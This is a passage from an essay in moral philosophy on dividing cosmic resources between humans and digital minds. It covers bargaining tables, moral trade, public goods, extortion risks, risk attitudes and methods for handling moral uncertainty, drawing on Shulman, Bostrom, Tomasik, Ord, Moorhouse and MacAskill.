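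The Arb Research critic is less sure that deontology demands so little, because at least one philosopher has argued that contractualism requires as much aid as utilitarianism does. The critic guesses that contractualism wouldn't require humans to give everything to super-beneficiaries, because they are unlikely to die or suffer seriously without the transfer. That may be too optimistic, since Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase obsolete digital minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. A mind that could live for centuries but faces deletion after a week has an urgent claim to more compute.

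Digital minds may also have rights. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin warn that people might deceive, coerce, copy and destroy them in ways that would be grave violations if done to humans. Even if digital minds received 99.99% of resources, people could still wrong them in all these ways.

Designers could try to prevent conflict by creating minds that are content with their share. Bostrom and Shulman think it is generally permissible to give an AI specific motivations, and that we should prefer minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. But they deny that informed consent reliably protects an AI's interests, especially when someone has engineered the consent. An unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members would all agree to the arrangement.

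## Bargains and gambles over resources

Others might not agree to the division that would be best. Suppose two parties are about to compete for all accessible resources, and each has an even chance of winning. If it won, the human side would bring about policy A, in which humans get everything, and the utilitarian side would bring about policy B, in which super-beneficiaries do. They could instead agree on a division, such as policy C, in which humans get 0.01%.

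The table rates each outcome for each side from 0% (getting nothing) to 100% (getting everything), with the human side first. It compares an even lottery between A and B, which is worth 50% to both sides, with two ways of dividing the resources. "Level off" means that a side gets 90% of its possible benefit from 0.01% of resources, as humans did in the earlier model.

| Human returns | Utilitarian returns | Even lottery | Policy C | Even split |
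|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level off | Linear | 50%, 50% | 90%, 99.99% | Over 99.99%, 50% |
| Level off | Level off | 50%, 50% | 90%, over 99.99% | Over 99.99%, over 99.99% |
| Linear | Linear | 50%, 50% | 0.01%, 99.99% | 50%, 50% |
| Level off | Rise with the square of resources | 50%, 50% | 90%, 99.98% | Over 99.99%, 25% |

When only human returns level off, both sides gain greatly from policy C, even at quite uneven odds, since humans prefer C unless their chance of winning is above 90%. A stronger human side could ask for only slightly more. With a 99% chance of winning, it would need only about 0.11% of resources to do as well as it would in the lottery. The utilitarian side would then get 99.89% of what it wants instead of a 1% chance of everything.

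*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) compares agreements like this to insurance. An insurance company hardly cares about gaining or losing a few million dollars, but its customers do, so both benefit from a contract that moves the risk to the company. Such agreements can benefit both sides even if only one has diminishing returns.

If both sides' returns level off, almost any division satisfies both. Humans could have any share from 0.01% to 99.99%, and each side would still get at least 90% of its possible benefit.

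If both sides have linear returns and want different things, a division gives them no more than the lottery does in expectation. A 30% share is worth as much as a 30% chance of everything. Humans with an even chance of winning would therefore refuse policy C and be indifferent between the lottery and an even split. By agreeing to a division, the two sides could still save whatever they would have spent on fighting.

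The last row is based on Tomasik's example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would then produce only a quarter of the value, so this person would rather toss a coin for everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. They would also threaten only large human shares, because policy C gives them 99.98% of what they want.

It matters who negotiates for digital minds. If each mind's welfare levels off, a fixed group of them bargaining for themselves could be in the second row, content with half of all resources or much less. By the replication argument, a total utilitarian who also speaks for minds that don't exist yet would be in the first row, and would lose half of the possible value by accepting half of the resources. The value claim makes no difference to the self-interested minds, because they care about their own welfare,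 not the moral value it adds.

Tomasik expects each side's share to reflect its chance of winning, regardless of what anyone thinks is fair. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weighting people's interests by their bargaining power comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to negotiators who care about the vulnerable. Minds that don't exist yet have no bargaining power, so they depend on existing people who want good lives for them.

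### Moral trade

The utilitarian side may want policy B for moral reasons and gain nothing from it personally. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to the poor if he gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the result is better overall.

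In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to the whole accessible universe. Suppose most people would be almost fully satisfied with a "common-sense utopia" on a modest scale, while a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy. Both groups would get nearly the best future they could imagine. This is the same case as the first row of the table, except that what levels off is a moral view rather than human self-interest.

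The utilitarians might be able to buy those galaxies even if they started with few resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but could acquire most of the coins, because their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, a minority who cared about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better, if better treatment were cheap.

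Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much smaller gains when both views are linear in resources and neither discounts the future. The best use of resources on one view is probably very specific, and nearly worthless on the other. Mixing the two uses would then achieve little more than letting each side use its own share. Views that seem similar can be especially hard to reconcile. If Annie and Bob both value worship but disagree about which god, they want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Either might find it easier to trade with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

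One exception is when a single use of resources serves both views. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. If these beings achieved 80% of the possible value on each view, both groups would do better than under an even split, which would give each group 50%.

The human and utilitarian sides might find a similar compromise. Someone who wants as many human descendants as possible, and is willing to count digital ones, could join a total utilitarian in filling galaxies with happy uploaded humans. This would work well only if uploaded humans were nearly as efficient as the best digital minds.

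Even a perfect compromise of this kind can at most double what two equal parties get from splitting the resources. Forethought points out in its work on moral public goods that a hundredfold gain would require a use of resources that was nearly ideal on a hundred views at once.

Two linear views can also gain from trade if they value particular resources differently. Suppose there are ten galaxies nearby and ten far away, and each side begins with five of each. The human side counts a nearby galaxy as worth three distant ones, while the utilitarian side values them all equally. If humans give up their five distant galaxies for three nearby ones, the trade looks like this:

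| Side | Before | After | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 near, 5 far | 8 near | 20 | 24 |
| Utilitarian | 5 near, 5 far | 2 near, 10 far | 10 | 12 |

Both sides gain 20%, although each values every additional galaxy of a given kind as much as the one before. Some groups might also want rocky planets to live on while others want stars for energy. Or one group might want resources soon, to benefit people alive now, while another is willing to wait.

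Moorhouse and MacAskill add that groups may have different attitudes to risk. For example, nobody may be able to tell in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose one party owns a nearby galaxy, and another offers it a claim to three distant ones, with a 50% chance that all three are empty and a 50% chance that none is. The claim is worth 1.5 galaxies on average. A party that values galaxies linearly would rather have the claim, but one that values them at their square root would rather have the certain galaxy, because ½ × √3 is about 0.87, which is less than 1. These two parties can trade, while two linear parties would have no such reason to unless they disagreed about the odds.

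### A good that everyone values a little

Forethought's work on moral public goods describes another way for people with linear preferences to gain from cooperation, and the gains can be much larger. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. They value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as they value civilisations of happy strangers, and don't care about simulations of anyone else. If they act alone, each fills their galaxy with simulations of themselves and gets 1,000 units of value. If they all create happy strangers instead, each gets one unit from every galaxy, or a million units in total.

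If the happy strangers were digital minds, something like policy C could result from an agreement among humans alone. This could happen even if humans had linear preferences that made the human estimate false. A weak concern for the happiness of others would be enough, as long as most humans shared it.

But each person does even better by leaving the others to contribute. Someone who fills one galaxy with simulations while everyone else creates happy strangers gets 1,000 + 999,999 = 1,000,999 units. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes. Forethought found voluntary contracts less promising than it had hoped, since people might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, which would leave them no reason to contribute.

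### Keeping the agreement

Ord argues that moral trade requires two kinds of trust. In his example, Victoria needs to know that Paul really has stopped eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make contracts practically unbreakable, which would help with the first kind. The second is harder to establish, because no contract can show what people would have done without it. For example, humans might demand payment for letting digital minds settle distant galaxies that the humans never intended to use.

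Distance also makes agreements harder to renegotiate. Tomasik notes that the Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light years across, so a message from its edge to the centre and back would take 110 million years. He thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. The factions could each take a region, or agree on what every probe should build. But the agreement would have to last for billions of years among minds that keep learning and changing, and he doubts they would reliably keep their original goals.

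Bargaining early might also make humans easier to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with weak linear preferences may get most of what they want from a deal made while they still lack many ordinary goods. The same deal would do little for them once they were very rich.

Threats could undo the gains from trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or she carries out the threat, Bob may think the world is worse than it would have been without her. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

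If both the welfare claim and the value claim hold, and suffering takes the same resources to produce as happiness, then using 1% of resources to produce threatened suffering lowers the value of the future from 100% to 98%. If the same resources can produce suffering that is a hundred times as bad as the happiness is good, 1% is enough to cancel almost all of that value. On bounded views that count goods and bads separately, a much smaller fraction could be enough. Whatever makes digital minds efficient at producing happiness might also mean that threats of suffering require few resources. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that any consensus policy should limit the potential for producing suffering very efficiently, even if humans have to give something up.

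### A gamble on a larger future

Curves that make people willing to compromise also make them cautious about gambles. In the 2025 forum symposium, MacAskill considered a choice between a common-sense utopia in our solar system for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. Let the smaller utopia have a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. If value is proportional to size, the gamble is worth

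0.1 × 20 = 2,

twice as much as the certain utopia. If value is the square root of size, the gamble is worth only

0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45.

MacAskill thought choosing the gamble would be problematic. His objection doesn't depend on a tiny probability, as the earlier one about a 0.001% chance did. He added that views with diminishing value also have serious problems, and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

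If the elasticity of value with respect to size is constant, the gamble is worse than the certain utopia only when that elasticity is below about 0.77. Small departures from the two claims can combine to bring it below that level. If welfare has an elasticity of 0.85 with respect to resources, and value is proportional to welfare, the gamble is worth about 1.28 times as much as the utopia. The same is true if welfare is proportional to resources and value has an elasticity of 0.85 with respect to welfare. But if both elasticities are 0.85, the overall elasticity is about 0.72, and the gamble is worth only 0.87 times as much as the utopia.

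Welfare elsewhere in the universe could reverse the choice again. If value is the square root of total welfare, and welfare equal to that of a thousand such utopias exists elsewhere whatever happens here, the gamble adds about twice as much expected value as the certain utopia.

### Diminishing value or caution about risk

Someone might refuse the gamble for either of two reasons. They might think that the twentieth happy society adds less value than the first. Or they might think that twenty happy societies are exactly twenty times as good as one, but that it would be reckless to risk the only one we can be sure of.

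No choice between gambles can distinguish these explanations if both people rank gambles by the expected square root of total welfare. Their choices between certain outcomes can't distinguish them either, because both people always prefer more welfare to less.

This matters because the gamble-based scale that Moorhouse and MacAskill use relies on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem assumes four things about how someone ranks prospects:

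- The person can compare any two prospects.
- The ranking never goes in a circle.
- If one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of them is better.

The person therefore ranks gambles by the expected value of some function, and Moorhouse and MacAskill define value as that function. For both of the people who refuse the gamble, the function is the square root of total welfare. So by this definition, both place less value on each additional unit of welfare as the total grows, although the second person denies it.

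Measured this way, the value claim means only that we should be neutral about risks to total welfare. Someone could reject the definition and say that twenty equally happy societies contain twenty times as much goodness as one, whatever gambles people should take. They would then need another way to measure goodness and a separate account of how much caution is reasonable. In bargaining, either explanation gives a person the same reason to prefer a guaranteed share to a lottery.

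The ambiguity doesn't arise for prioritarians and group prioritarians, who can disagree with total utilitarians even when nothing is uncertain.

### When a total utilitarian should be cautious

The welfare claim matters for gambles because a total utilitarian is risk-neutral about welfare, but is risk-neutral about resources only if welfare is proportional to resources.

In the earlier worked example, a digital mind with *x* units of compute has √(*x* − 100) units of welfare. Suppose a total utilitarian has 20,000 units of compute and can gamble them on a 10% chance of 400,000, with nothing otherwise:

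| Limit on the number of minds | Welfare with 20,000 units | Welfare with 400,000 units | Expected welfare of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 minds | 1,000 | About 6,245 | About 625 |

A total utilitarian should take the gamble if builders can create more minds, and refuse it if a law limits the population to 100. Their ethics are the same in both cases, but with a fixed population, the extra compute would go to minds that have less and less to gain from it.

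The welfare claim can also fail in a way that makes a total utilitarian reckless. In the same example, one with exactly 100 units of compute can produce no welfare, so they would trade it all for even a small chance of 200 units, which would yield 10 units of welfare.

Someone who refuses to gamble with galaxies could therefore be a strict total utilitarian. Finding out whether they reject the value claim would require offering them a gamble over welfare itself, such as a choice between one life for certain and a 10% chance of twenty equally happy lives.

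### Uncertainty about which view is right

A person may also be unsure whether value is linear. The natural approach, weighting each moral view by its probability, requires a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with three utilitarian views, each with a probability of one third. One sets no limits on value, another limits both how good and how bad an outcome can be, and the third limits only how good it can be.

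| Outcome | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

In this table, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is 1 on every view. The common-sense utopia has an average value of about 0.53, so it is as good as a gamble with about a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

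But setting that difference at 1 for every view is arbitrary. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider matching the views in pairs. Someone who puts no limits on value and someone who limits only the good make the same trade-offs between bad outcomes, so the worst feasible future should plausibly be equally bad on both views. Making it −10,000 on both means multiplying the "no limits" column by 10,000. The two views that limit the good already match on how good the good outcomes are, so they can stay as they are.

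The best feasible future is now worth 10,000 on the unlimited view and only 1 on each of the others, for an average of 3,334. The common-sense utopia has an average value of about 0.87, so it is only as good as a 0.026% chance of the best feasible future.

The choice of scale can also reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one:

| Option | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
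|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the figures above give the safety-focused option an average value of 0.53 on the original scale and the upside-focused option −333. After matching in pairs, the averages are about 167 and 1,667. Almost all of the −333 comes from the view that limits only the good, so the original scale does not give the three views equal influence. On the matched scale, the unlimited view determines the result.

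A third method adjusts each view so that its values have the same statistical spread across a range of possible outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that this makes the safety-focused option only slightly more attractive than the other. They are reluctant to draw strong conclusions, but think that under the most plausible methods the unlimited view should have the most influence on choices between options that are better than extinction.

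This affects the case for policy C as a hedge against moral error. Suppose someone gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and to a view on which only human benefit matters. If the best outcome on each view counts as 1, policies A and B have an average value of about 0.5, while policy C has about 0.95. Policy C would still be the best choice for someone 99.98% confident in total utilitarianism.

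If the total utilitarian's best outcome counts as 10,000 instead, policy C loses 1 unit on that view compared with policy B and gains only 0.9 on the other, so B is slightly better at even odds. If the best outcome counts as a million, C loses 100 units and is better than B only for someone who gives total utilitarianism less than about a 0.9% chance of being right. In all these cases, C is still far better than A at even odds.

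Shulman and Bostrom note that on some ways of handling moral uncertainty, people should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if they think this is unlikely to be the best use of resources. They find it more plausible that people should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if they think it would probably be better not to.

Treating moral views like parties to a bargain is one way to support their judgment. Someone who gives total utilitarianism a 60% chance could compare policy C with a lottery that has a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A. Policy C is better than this lottery on both views, and showing this doesn't require a common scale for the two views.

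The weakness of this approach is that the person has to choose the lottery. Ord notes that a real trade has a default, what would happen if the parties failed to agree, but that moral uncertainty has no equivalent. Someone who could bring about policy B would have no reason to treat the lottery as the alternative. The comparison is more compelling when the human and utilitarian sides are different people, because neither can count on getting everything.
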